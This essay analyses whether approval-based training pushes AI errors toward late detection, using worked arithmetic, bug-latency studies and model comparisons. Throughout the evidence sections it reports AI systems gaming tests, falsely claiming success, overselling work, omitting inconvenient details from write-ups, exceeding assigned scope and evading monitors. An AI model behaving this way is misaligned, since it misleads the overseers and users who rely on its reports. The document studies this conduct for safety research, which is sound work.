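# Objections to the claim that training AI on evaluators' approval shifts its errors toward late detection

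## What the claim says and three ways to measure it

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents. Later stages turn it into an assistant. In much of this later training, the model produces an output, an *evaluator* judges it, and the training makes well-judged outputs more likely. Evaluators can be people, other models, or automated checks such as software tests.

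A mistake counts against an output only if the evaluator notices it, and some mistakes stay hidden for weeks or years. One argument in AI safety is therefore that training a system on evaluators' approval will remove the mistakes they catch and leave the ones they miss. Whether this is true, and how much it matters if it is, depends on which measure one uses.

### From verdicts to training

The best-known method of this kind is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer. Then the first model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and developers train the first model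 to get higher scores. They use a reward model in this last step because having people rate every answer would cost too much.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward model. For a request x and two candidate answers, y¹ and y⁰, the model assigns each answer a score r, and the probability that a person picks y¹ is

σ(r(x, y¹) − r(x, y⁰)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

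When two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time, and an answer that leads by 2 wins about 88% of the time. Training fits the scores to people's actual choices as closely as possible, so a flaw lowers an answer's score only as far as the flaw, or something that tends to go with it, affected those choices. The people choosing have limited time, context and attention.

Evaluators need not be human. Lambert also describes training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the output and the result sets the score. In other cases the evaluator is a model. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) trains agents that operate a desktop computer, and a vision model judges whether the agent has finished its task. Learning slows down if the vision model rejects a success, but if it approves a failure, the training reinforces the behaviour that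 failed. *Evaluator optimization* means training a system, or selecting among systems, so that the outputs score better with evaluators of any of these kinds.

The claim is easy to confuse with *over-optimization*. Lambert explains that in over-optimization the training score keeps rising while real quality first improves and then declines, because the score was never quite the right target. The claim about late detection concerns the mix of mistakes rather than overall quality, so it could hold while overall quality is still improving.

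### Errors that surface late

Suppose an online shop asks an AI coding tool in September for a function that works out each subscriber's next billing date. The tool writes a few lines of code that add one to the month number. The reviewer runs the code, gets October, reads it and approves it. The function also works in October and November, but in December it returns month 13 and renewals stop.

The *detection latency* of that error is the three months between when it was made and when it was discovered. A misspelled variable name in the same function would have crashed it on the reviewer's first run, so the latency would have been minutes. The misspelling is an *early-caught error*, one that the review at delivery finds. Errors that pass that review and show up only later, if ever, are *late-surfacing errors*, like the billing fault.

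Real cases look much the same. An ordinary software fault with a latency of two weeks caused an outage in Google's cloud services, and Willison (2025) reproduces part of Google's account. On May 29, 2025, Google added new checks to a component called Service Control and rolled the code out region by region. Nobody noticed the fault during the rollout because the faulty lines would run only after a certain kind of policy change, which nobody made until June 12. The new policy data contained blank fields and spread worldwide within seconds, crashing the component everywhere.

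Software researchers have measured this quantity for years under various names. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) calls it time-to-detect and reports a median of 4.8 days for bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source programs with generated inputs. For bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, found a median of 0.7 years and a mean of 2.1. The difference between these medians suggests that latency depends as much on who or what is looking as on the error itself. Latency also excludes the time needed for repair. A survey of operating-system bugs, *SoK* (2026), puts the median time from first crash to fix at 35 days.

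Sorting errors into early and late is a simplification, but the data partly support it. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) reports that, in its Java and Python projects as in earlier studies, developers fix many faults on the same day or within the week, and most of the rest last far longer, up to months or years. *Latent Mutants* (2025) cites earlier work in which real faults lay dormant for 90 days to 11 years.

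### One claim, three readings

The claim is that training an AI system on evaluators' approval shifts its errors towards ones that are detected late. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) makes a similar but broader argument about goals that are easy to measure, and *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies it to research done by AI.

"Shifts towards" can mean at least three things:

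- The *late share* rises: late-surfacing errors become a larger fraction of all errors.
- The *late rate* rises: there are more late-surfacing errors per task, whatever happens to the other errors.
- The total harm from late-surfacing errors rises.

People switch between these three measures without noticing, and the literature makes this easy. Bowkis and colleagues write that the mistakes in AI-generated research are "concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch". Taken literally, that is a claim about share. But they are worried about harm. A research programme could conclude that a dangerous system is safe, and developers could deploy it before anyone finds the mistake. One such error might be enough, even if the share and the rate were both tiny.

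### The arithmetic

A system might make 80 early-caught errors and 20 late-surfacing ones in 1,000 tasks. Evaluator optimization might then reduce the early-caught errors to 8 and the late-surfacing ones to 10.

The late share rose from 20% (20 of 100 errors) to 56% (10 of 18), while the late rate halved from 20 per 1,000 tasks to 10. For this system, the claim is therefore true on the share reading but false on the rate reading.

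Latency also gives different results depending on whether it is averaged or totaled. Suppose an error caught early lasts 1 day and one that surfaces late lasts 100. Before training, the errors go undiscovered for a total of 80 × 1 + 20 × 100 = 2,080 days, or 20.8 days per error. After training, the total is 8 × 1 + 10 × 100 = 1,008 days, or 56 days per error. Mean latency has nearly tripled, even though total latency has fallen by about half and no individual error takes longer to find than before. A headline such as "AI errors now take almost three times as long to discover" would be accurate but would badly mislead most readers.

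There is a general rule behind the change in share, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Let L and E be the numbers of late and early errors before training, and let s_L and s_E be the fractions of each that survive it. Afterwards there are L × s_L late errors and E × s_E early ones, so

new odds of late to early = old odds × (s_L / s_E).

In the example, the odds that an error is late start at 20/80 = 0.25. Half of the late errors and a tenth of the early ones survive training, so the new odds are 0.25 × 0.5/0.1 = 1.25. That is a share of 1.25/2.25, or 56% again. The share rises whenever late errors survive training at a higher rate than early ones, however few errors remain. If training left 1% of the late errors and 0.2% of the early ones, the share would still rise to 56%, even though almost no errors would remain.

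For someone who only uses the finished work, the rate is roughly all that matters, and their chance of being let down by something that passed review has halved. But the share matters a good deal to anyone who judges quality by what review catches. Before training, review caught four errors for every one it missed. A manager who has learned that ratio and now sees 8 caught errors will expect 2 hidden ones, when there are actually 10. The manager's estimate is too low by a factor of five, which is exactly s_L / s_E. Although the work has improved, the number of errors caught at review is no longer a reliable guide to how many remain.

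Measuring harm requires two more quantities, because total harm from late errors is the number of tasks times the late rate times the average harm per late error. When the late rate halves, total harm still rises if one of the other two factors more than doubles while the other stays the same. The number of tasks could easily grow that much. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI agents can produce more research than people can, and produce it faster, which means more errors in total and more pressure on reviewers to hurry. If the old system did 1,000 tasks with a late rate of 2% and the improved one does 3,000 with a late rate of 1%, the number of late errors rises from 20 to 30.

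Error-days measure harm only roughly. Google's fault did no damage for two weeks, then did all of it at once. A fault that corrupts a few customer records each night does harm in proportion to its latency, and possibly more if other work builds on the bad records.

### Selective removal and conversion

The example so far shows *selective removal*, in which training removes early-caught errors faster than late-surfacing ones and adds no new ones. In *conversion*, training turns errors that reviewers would have caught into errors that they miss, or adds new hidden ones. Suppose the same training leaves 8 early-caught errors, as before, but 30 late-surfacing ones.

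| Per 1,000 tasks | Before training | After selective removal | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-caught errors | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Late-surfacing errors | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| All errors | 100 | 18 | 38 |
| Late share | 20% | 56% | 79% |
| Mean latency (days) | 20.8 | 56 | 79 |
| Total error-days | 2,080 | 1,008 | 3,008 |

After conversion, all three readings are true if harm is measured in error-days. The total number of errors has still dropped by 62%, so a developer could report in good faith that training had removed most of the system's mistakes. Review finds 8 errors in both right-hand columns, and that is the only number visible on delivery day, so nobody can tell selective removal from conversion by counting what reviewers catch.

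Different changes could also produce the same net figure of 30. Training may have left all 20 of the original late errors in place and turned 10 caught errors into hidden ones. Or it may have removed half of the original late errors while turning 20 caught errors into hidden ones, which would more than cancel the progress. These two cases call for different remedies, but we can't tell from the totals which one occurred.

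Any filter produces something like selective removal. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents 22 failures in a personal-assistant system built on language models, each of which went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system's 4,286 automated tests detected almost none of these failures because, as Wu explains, anything the tests caught never became a silent incident. The filter here is a test suite rather than training, but the effect on the remaining failures is the same. The hidden failures were left over after the tests removed the others, not created by the tests.

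*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest illustration of conversion. In one experiment, a small coding model was rewarded for passing the two simplest of each problem's tests, a reward chosen to imitate how people check code in a hurry. After this training, human reviewers with ten minutes per program approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs than before, while the share of correct programs barely changed. The trained model wrote partly wrong programs that passed the reviewers' own tests, and it made fewer of the common errors that people look for. Its code was also harder to read.

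The distinction affects what an objection can refute. Selective removal alone can raise the late share but not the late rate, so someone who accepts only selective removal can still agree that training makes delivered work more reliable. The rate reading requires conversion. An objector who proves that late errors halved has refuted the rate reading, but the late share is still 56%. To refute the share reading, the objector has to show that training removes at least as large a proportion of late errors as of early ones. Showing that total errors fell, by however much, does not by itself settle either reading, since they fall in both of the right-hand columns.

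### Which evidence bears on which reading

Experiments with known answers come closest to testing share and rate together, because the experimenters can count the errors that reviewers missed. Wen and colleagues report that on one question-answering task the false-positive rate, the fraction of wrong answers that reviewers accept, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after RLHF. To make the comparison fair, they computed it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This isolates conversion but leaves out any error that training removed outright. If a different model's wrong answers fell from 100 to 40 while the fraction that reviewers accepted rose from 41% to 65%, the number of accepted wrong answers would fall from 41 to 26. In the actual experiment correctness hardly changed, so on those tasks the late rate very probably rose along with the share. The experiment stops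 at the reviewer's verdict, so it doesn't measure latency or harm.

Histories of bug fixes, by contrast, record real latencies, often over decades, but they list only errors that somebody found, usually without the number of tasks that produced them. Researchers can use them to estimate the late share among discovered errors, but to estimate the late rate they also need a count of the changes that developers made. The averages depend on which fixes are included. Qu first found a mean latency of 2.8 years in 9,876 recent fixes, then 2.1 years in the full history of 125,183 bugs. For networking code, the mean fell from 5.2 years to 2.9. The recent fixes came from a single year and included a backlog of very old bugs, which raised the average. The same composition effect raised the mean from 20.8 days to 56 in the worked example. Averages for recent code are too low, because its slow bugs are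 still hidden. *SoK* attributes a dip in its latest figures to this *right-censoring*.

The third measure is harm, and the best sources for it are detailed accounts of single incidents, like Google's report or Wu's 22 case histories. They show how long an error lay hidden, who noticed it and what harm it did. Because these accounts include only errors that surfaced late, the late share in Wu's collection would be 100% whatever had been done to the models. Wu suggests that operators of AI agents routinely publish how long their silent failures last, as a measure of reliability. Those figures would help to estimate the harm from a single late error, but estimating total harm would also require counting late errors and the tasks they came from.

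## The case for the claim and the premises it needs

The claim began as an argument about what training rewards, not as a finding about errors. Its broadest version is in *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF.

### Goals that are easy to measure

Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for an action that would win his vote. Christiano argues that these methods suit any goal whose results are easy to measure within a short time. They are little use for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can run that trial and measure the result. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between persuading someone and helping them find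 out what is true.

The measurable goal in each pair is already easier to pursue. Christiano argues that "machine learning will widen the gap", because a machine can try far more strategies than a person can. He predicts that developers will train systems on measurable stand-ins for what they care about, and that the stand-ins will diverge from the real goals over time. People will notice this and fix the stand-ins for a while, but he expects the fixes to become too difficult for human reasoning as the whole system grows more complex.

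Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, restates the argument step by step and finds that it does not fully explain why society could not reverse course or how bad the result would be. Christiano needs both explanations because he concludes that humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. The claim about late detection is more modest and needs only the early steps, plus the fact that every rating has a deadline. A failure after the rating cannot lower the score unless the rater foresaw it or somebody later feeds it back into training. The reviewer approved the billing function in September, so training on that approval would reinforce code that fails in December.

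Christiano still holds a version of this view. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He added that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

### Errors that match the reviewers' blind spots

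Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute come closest to stating the claim. They examine a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making more powerful AI systems safe. They argue that the research could go badly wrong even if the agents are not secretly sabotaging it.

In the mechanism they call optimisation pressure, an agent is trained on human judgement that is systematically wrong on some tasks. The agent learns to produce work that looks correct to the judges, but on those tasks looking correct is weak evidence of being correct. The errors that remain will therefore resemble the ones people don't spot. People who later review the agent's research are likely to miss these errors too, because human reviewers share many of the same biases.

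The argument so far requires only selective removal. Bowkis and colleagues also say that the pressure could make errors increasingly hard to spot, which may amount to conversion. Their paper doesn't separate the two, but the argument for selective removal is stronger because it requires only that training cannot penalize errors that judges miss.

They also compare AI research with human research, rather than comparing agents before and after approval training. They argue that errors in AI research will be harder to find, partly because agents are optimised for human approval more than human researchers are. Such errors could be harder to find even if approval training had no effect on the mix of errors. One of their other reasons is that agents make mistakes no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test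 is for. A reviewer might well overlook the file name, but the mistake doesn't depend on training for approval. Hidden errors in AI work therefore don't by themselves show that training on evaluators' approval caused them.

The argument applies to some kinds of work much more than others. Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy:

- *Crisp* tasks have clear criteria. People can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a theorem is one example, and writing the code for an experiment is another.
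- *Fuzzy* tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. An example is deciding what a research paper implies.

The problem arises in fuzzy tasks that are *hard to supervise*, where people's judgement is systematically flawed. One example in safety research is deciding how much we can learn about a powerful model from a test on a small, weak one. Other fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise one without trouble, so their feedback is good.

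Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar divide in what agents can do. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. This shows that agents are weaker on the fuzzy part. It doesn't show that their errors there stay hidden, since the expert graders saw the failure.

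Crisp tasks don't guarantee early detection either. The billing function is about as crisp as a task can be, and its error still got past review. Wen and colleagues also got their coding result on a crisp task, by rewarding a model for passing an incomplete set of tests. Early detection depends on how much of the relevant behaviour the check covers. Somebody can usually extend the check on a crisp task, but nobody may know how to on a task that is hard to supervise.

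Bowkis and colleagues concede that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch. Their examples include coding tasks with no possible solution, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Testers could count these failures because they knew that any apparent success had to be false. Bowkis and colleagues worry about harder tasks, where testers have no such advance knowledge.

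### What users and testers have seen

Ryan Greenblatt describes something close to the predicted pattern in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), published by Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where he works. He uses AI agents heavily there and reports that they oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. This happens mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program can't easily check. Work seems to go well, and later he realises that it was going "much less well than you had initially thought". His impression is that models are improving faster at making their outputs seem good than at making them good.

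In one case, Greenblatt asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could do other work while waiting and accept interruptions. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, and its report presented the leftover old code as an "additive approach". The existing tests passed because the code they exercised had not changed, but a quick spot check exposed the problem, so in the terms used here the error was early-caught. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up some new computers and said the job was done, even though the script had printed errors. Greenblatt discovered the problem only when he began using the machines, which makes it a late-surfacing error.

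Greenblatt suspects the cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. The parts that models skipped were typically ones they were more likely to fail at and that a program couldn't easily check. He guesses that training rewarded leaving out such parts without mentioning it. But he also says that for many of his examples it isn't clear how much of the problem was misbehavior and how much was lack of ability. When he asked the model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't, so asking directly can reveal some of these errors.

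This is one heavy user's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. Greenblatt says his use is unusual because he often leaves agents to run for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities. He expects much less trouble in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly unfinished than 4.5 but cheated more, and he had moved on to different tasks at about the time it came out, so comparing the two models doesn't reveal a trend.

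In a more controlled test, the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's achieved nothing.

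The write-ups made the work look better. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Their transcripts show they recognised that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, and that the behaviour might be cheating, confusion or incoherence.

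This task had a numerical score, which should have put it towards the crisp end, but submissions could still look better than they were. The researchers found the problems by checking every submission, so these errors were caught early. Someone who read only the write-ups might have found out much later, after building on a method that didn't work. The test also didn't compare the models with the same models before approval training. It shows that a gap between looking right and being right exists in capable models, but not what caused the gap or whether it is growing.

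### Four premises

To get from these arguments and observations to a shift in errors, the claim needs four premises:

1. As models improve, late-surfacing errors do not fall as fast as early-caught ones.
2. The two kinds of error have partly separate causes.
3. Evaluators do not improve fast enough to catch the errors that training leaves behind.
4. Systems do not earn the reward for looking right mostly by being right.

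Each of the four main objections to the claim denies one of them.

| Premise | Objection that denies it | Late share if the premise is false | Late rate if the premise is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late errors fall more slowly | More capable models make fewer errors of every kind | Does not rise | Does not rise |
| Causes are partly separate | Visible and hidden errors have the same causes | Does not rise | Does not rise |
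| Evaluators improve too slowly | Reviewers and tools improve along with the models | Does not rise | Does not rise |
| Looking right is not mostly earned by being right | Feedback training makes answers more accurate | Can still rise | Does not rise |

**Late errors fall more slowly than early ones.** This premise is nearly the same as the share reading, but it covers everything that changes between one model and the next, including more data and larger models as well as approval training. If late errors fall at least as fast as early ones overall, the late share can't rise, and the late rate falls whenever the early rate does.

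However, an objector has to show more than a general improvement. In the worked example, approval training with conversion left 8 early-caught and 30 late-surfacing errors per 1,000 tasks. If a more capable model then halves both, 4 and 15 remain. The late rate is now below the original 20, so the rate reading fails, but the late share is still 79%. Selective removal left 8 and 10. To bring the late share back to 20% from there, the other improvements would have to reduce late errors by a factor five times as large as the factor for early errors, for instance by halving early errors to 4 and cutting late errors to a tenth, leaving 1.

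**Causes are partly separate.** If the same carelessness causes both the misspelled variable and the billing fault, training that reduces carelessness to prevent misspellings also prevents billing faults. When early errors fall from 80 to 8, late errors then fall from 20 to 2, and late errors' share of the total stays at 20%. Conversion also becomes hard to explain, because it requires something that produces hidden errors while visible ones decline.

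The word "partly" makes this premise difficult to refute. Suppose 10 of 20 late errors share their causes with the early ones, and training cuts those 10 to 1 but doesn't affect the other 10. That leaves 11 late errors and 8 early ones, so 58% of the remaining errors are late. The rate of late errors has fallen by almost half, but an objector who wants to defeat the share reading this way needs nearly all the late errors to share their causes with the early ones.

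**Evaluators improve too slowly.** Even if the system doesn't change, better evaluators can catch errors at delivery that would otherwise have surfaced late. If they catch 24 of the 30 late errors left after conversion, 32 errors are caught early and 6 surface late. The late share drops to 16% and the late rate to 6, both below where they started. If developers then train on the improved verdicts, some of those errors may disappear.

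What counts as "fast enough" depends on how quickly new kinds of hidden error appear. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view as follows: better graders, and fixes for the tricks models use to score well, will help for the next few generations of models. On that view, this premise is weak in the near term and stronger later. Greenblatt finds that using a second AI as a reviewer helps but has systematic limits.

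**Being right is not the main way to look right.** Only the rate reading depends on this premise. If the easiest way to win approval is to do the work properly, training is unlikely to turn visible errors into hidden ones, and the late rate shouldn't rise. Selective removal can still raise the late share, because even an honest, improving system gets more correction for the mistakes its evaluators see than for the ones they miss. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, approval rose while correctness barely changed, so the premise held there, but that doesn't show how common such settings are.

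The table omits the harm reading because total harm can rise even if all four premises are false, provided companies give AI systems enough extra work. The cause would then be the volume of work, and harm would also rise with a system that nobody had trained on approval. Approval training would be a partial cause if clean reviews led companies to hand over more work than was justified given the hidden errors.

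How much harm a late error does also depends on the field. Bowkis and colleagues accept that in most fields later work exposes earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, until experiments and a new theory showed otherwise. Such correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In AI safety, Bowkis and colleagues argue, it may come only after developers have released a dangerous system.

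## Objection: more capable models make fewer errors of every kind

According to this objection, a system usually produces work that only looks right because it can't do the job properly. A coding model that handles dates badly may be unable to write anything better than a billing function that fails in December, but a model that handles dates well can write a correct function just as easily and get the same approval. Its better grasp of dates also prevents the December fault whether or not any reviewer would have thought to test for it. As models improve, every kind of error should therefore become rarer, including hidden errors.

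Much of the improvement also comes from pretraining, which doesn't involve evaluators. A model learns how calendars work, for example, by predicting text, and larger models trained on more data learn more. Nothing in pretraining favours fixing the errors a reviewer would notice. If most of the improvement comes from this stage, errors that surface late should fall about as fast as those caught early. That would defeat both the claim that late-detected errors become more frequent and the claim that they make up a growing share of all errors.

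Testing this means giving successive models the same tasks. Otherwise a drop in errors could simply mean that the tasks got easier.

### Successive models on the same tests

Developers publish many such comparisons in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Several concern tasks with no honest solution, like the coding tasks that Bowkis and colleagues cite. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, compares it with Opus 4.6 on such tasks, and *Reward Hacking* summarises the results. OpenAI built a related test of whether a model goes beyond its assigned scope when a task is very hard or impossible, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's measurements of how often models summarise their own coding work dishonestly.

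| Behaviour | Earlier model | Later model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |
| The same, when told not to cheat | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Cheating on impossible desktop tasks | Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Mythos Preview: 13.3% | *Reward Hacking* |
| The same, when told not to cheat | Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Mythos Preview: 3.8% | *Reward Hacking* |
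| Dishonest summaries of coding work | Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Fable 5: 4.6% | Digital Applied |
| Going beyond the assigned scope | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.0% | noze |

Every later model in the table did better than the earlier one, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. Progress hasn't been uniform, since Opus 4.7's 45% rate of cheating on impossible coding tasks was apparently no lower than Opus 4.6's, but the overall trend clearly favours the objection.

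The impossible tasks are odd support for this objection, though. It holds that a more capable model has less to cover up because it can do the work. No model can do an impossible task, so a lower rate there shows that the model behaves better when it is stuck. Developers may have trained that behavior directly, since these failures are easy for them to see. Both the objection and selective removal predict a steep fall in failures that testers know how to catch.

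The largest of these comparisons has a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to put anything incriminating in it. A flag is an evaluator's verdict, so if the evaluators relied on that reasoning, some of the fall in flags could be a fall in detection. This effect may be small in ordinary work, because OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes mostly from tests that instructed it to. OpenAI also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

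*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to separate visible failures from hidden ones. It starts with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. It then adds nine close variants of each prompt. Some reword the prompt, some add a compatible instruction, and others change a detail, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. A model counts as reliable on a prompt only if it passes the original and all nine variants.

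GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 61.6% of the original prompts but only 27.9% of the groups. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the prompts and 78.4% of the groups. Newer models from the same developer generally did better, and size wasn't the only reason. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 models with 70 billion parameters passed 57.1% and 71.0% of the groups, respectively.

Suppose a reviewer tries only the original prompt, and users later try the variants. The published scores then give the following split:

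| Share of all prompt groups | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the original prompt, so the reviewer sees it | 38.4% | 4.1% |
| Passes the original but fails a variant | 33.7% | 17.5% |
| Hidden failures as a share of all failing groups | 47% | 81% |

Visible failures fell by a factor of nine and hidden ones by a factor of two. The objection holds if the claim is about how often hidden failures occur, since a user of GPT-5 meets about half as many, but not if it is about the share of failures that are hidden, which rose.

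Part of the rise in share is arithmetic. Each group has ten chances to fail, and once failures are rare and scattered, a group with any failure will typically have just one. That failure falls on the original prompt a tenth of the time, so the hidden share drifts towards 90% for any model that gets good enough, with or without approval training. The rest of the rise could come from tuning models to IFEval, which has been public since 2023. Dong and colleagues mention that models can overfit to benchmark questions, and tuning a model to a known test would be the simplest form of evaluator optimization. The errors are easy to detect, since anyone can count words, so the study is better evidence of how little one test reveals than of faults that stay hidden for months.

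### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

The best-known evidence against the objection concerns older models. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science, and practical transformations of text such as reordering a schedule. Each question came in 15 natural wordings, which produced about 4.2 million answers. The researchers also asked people how hard the questions were and placed every question on a scale of expected human failure from 0 to 100.

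"Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable" sorted models' answers into correct, incorrect and *avoidant*. Avoidant answers include refusals, hedges and output that doesn't amount to an answer, which was common in the earliest models. Larger models, and models with further training to follow instructions, got more answers right. They also avoided far fewer questions, but gave plausible wrong answers to many of the questions that other models had avoided.

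Suppose an old model fails on 60 of 100 questions, avoiding 50 and getting 10 wrong, while a new one fails on 40, avoiding 5 and getting 35 wrong. The new model is better by the usual measure, accuracy, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Users notice a refusal at once but may miss a plausible wrong answer, so this is conversion even though the total number of failures fell.

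Zhou and colleagues provide only limited evidence on whether approval training was responsible. They had nine pairs of models with the same initial training, and only one model in each pair was trained further. The further-trained models avoided answering much less often and gave wrong answers much more often. But six of the pairs are BLOOM models, whose further training used a mixture of tasks and no human ratings. Only the three LLaMA pairs involve RLHF. Among models without any further training, larger ones also gave considerably more wrong answers. Greater capability therefore brought more wrong answers even where no evaluator had judged the outputs, which weakens the objection but doesn't support the claim about approval.

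In a second study, participants judged whether the models' answers were correct and, according to Futurism, got this wrong between 10% and 40% of the time. Both the models and the participants made few errors only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. Participants could tell which questions were hard but didn't reject the answers to them more often. Most participants weren't experts, and a specialist would presumably catch more errors. The study found that wrong answers became more common and that people often missed them, but it didn't establish that a newer model's wrong answers are harder to spot than an older model's.

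The models in the study date from 2020 to 2023, and none used external tools or long reasoning. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar failures from OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, but hand-picked examples can't show how often such failures occur. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that newer chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overstated findings more than older ones did when summarizing scientific articles, often where the original article had been careful. One explanation the researchers offer is that the people who rate answers during training prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. A reader who relies on the summary instead of reading the article is unlikely to notice the overstatement.

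The same shift from refusals to answers appears in a much more capable recent model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and gives both more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net score is slightly below its predecessor's, within the margin of error, and above that of every other Claude model. A new generation therefore need not lower every error rate, even on the same questions. But developers can partly control how readily a model answers. José Hernández-Orallo, one of Zhou's co-authors, has suggested a threshold above which a model would say it doesn't know.

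### Random errors and repeated runs

A different version of the objection asks whether errors have enough pattern to gather in reviewers' blind spots at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, such as a tendency to pick one particular wrong option on a multiple-choice question. Variance is the part that changes. *Error-incoherence* is the ratio of variance to total error. It is 0 when a model fails the same way every time and 1 when its errors are entirely inconsistent.

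The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the random part of their error became. This held even for repeated attempts at a single question, where long attempts were about as accurate as short ones but less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions is noisy.

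If hard-task errors are mostly random, repetition can expose them. Suppose the coding tool forgets December in one run out of five. Five independent runs will all contain the fault only about three times in 10,000, so if any of the five programs has it, comparing them will almost always reveal it. If the tool forgets December every time, the programs will agree and the comparison won't reveal the fault. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this contrast with 320 answers per question from o4-mini. When they averaged the answers in groups, variance shrank in proportion to group size and bias did not change. *Beyond accuracy*, a medical study, ran twelve models three times each on assessment tasks and found several that looked excellent on one run and failed outright on another, which a single run would have missed.

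However, an error that occurs at random from run to run isn't necessarily visible. The tool that leaves out December one time in five still produces a fault that the September reviewer can't see. Training on approval may have removed the random errors that cause a crash on the first try and left this one. Comparing the five programs reveals the fault only if someone runs them all on a December date. Dong and colleagues faced a related limit. Drawing about a dozen answers and keeping one that passed made models much more reliable, but they needed a program to check which answers passed.

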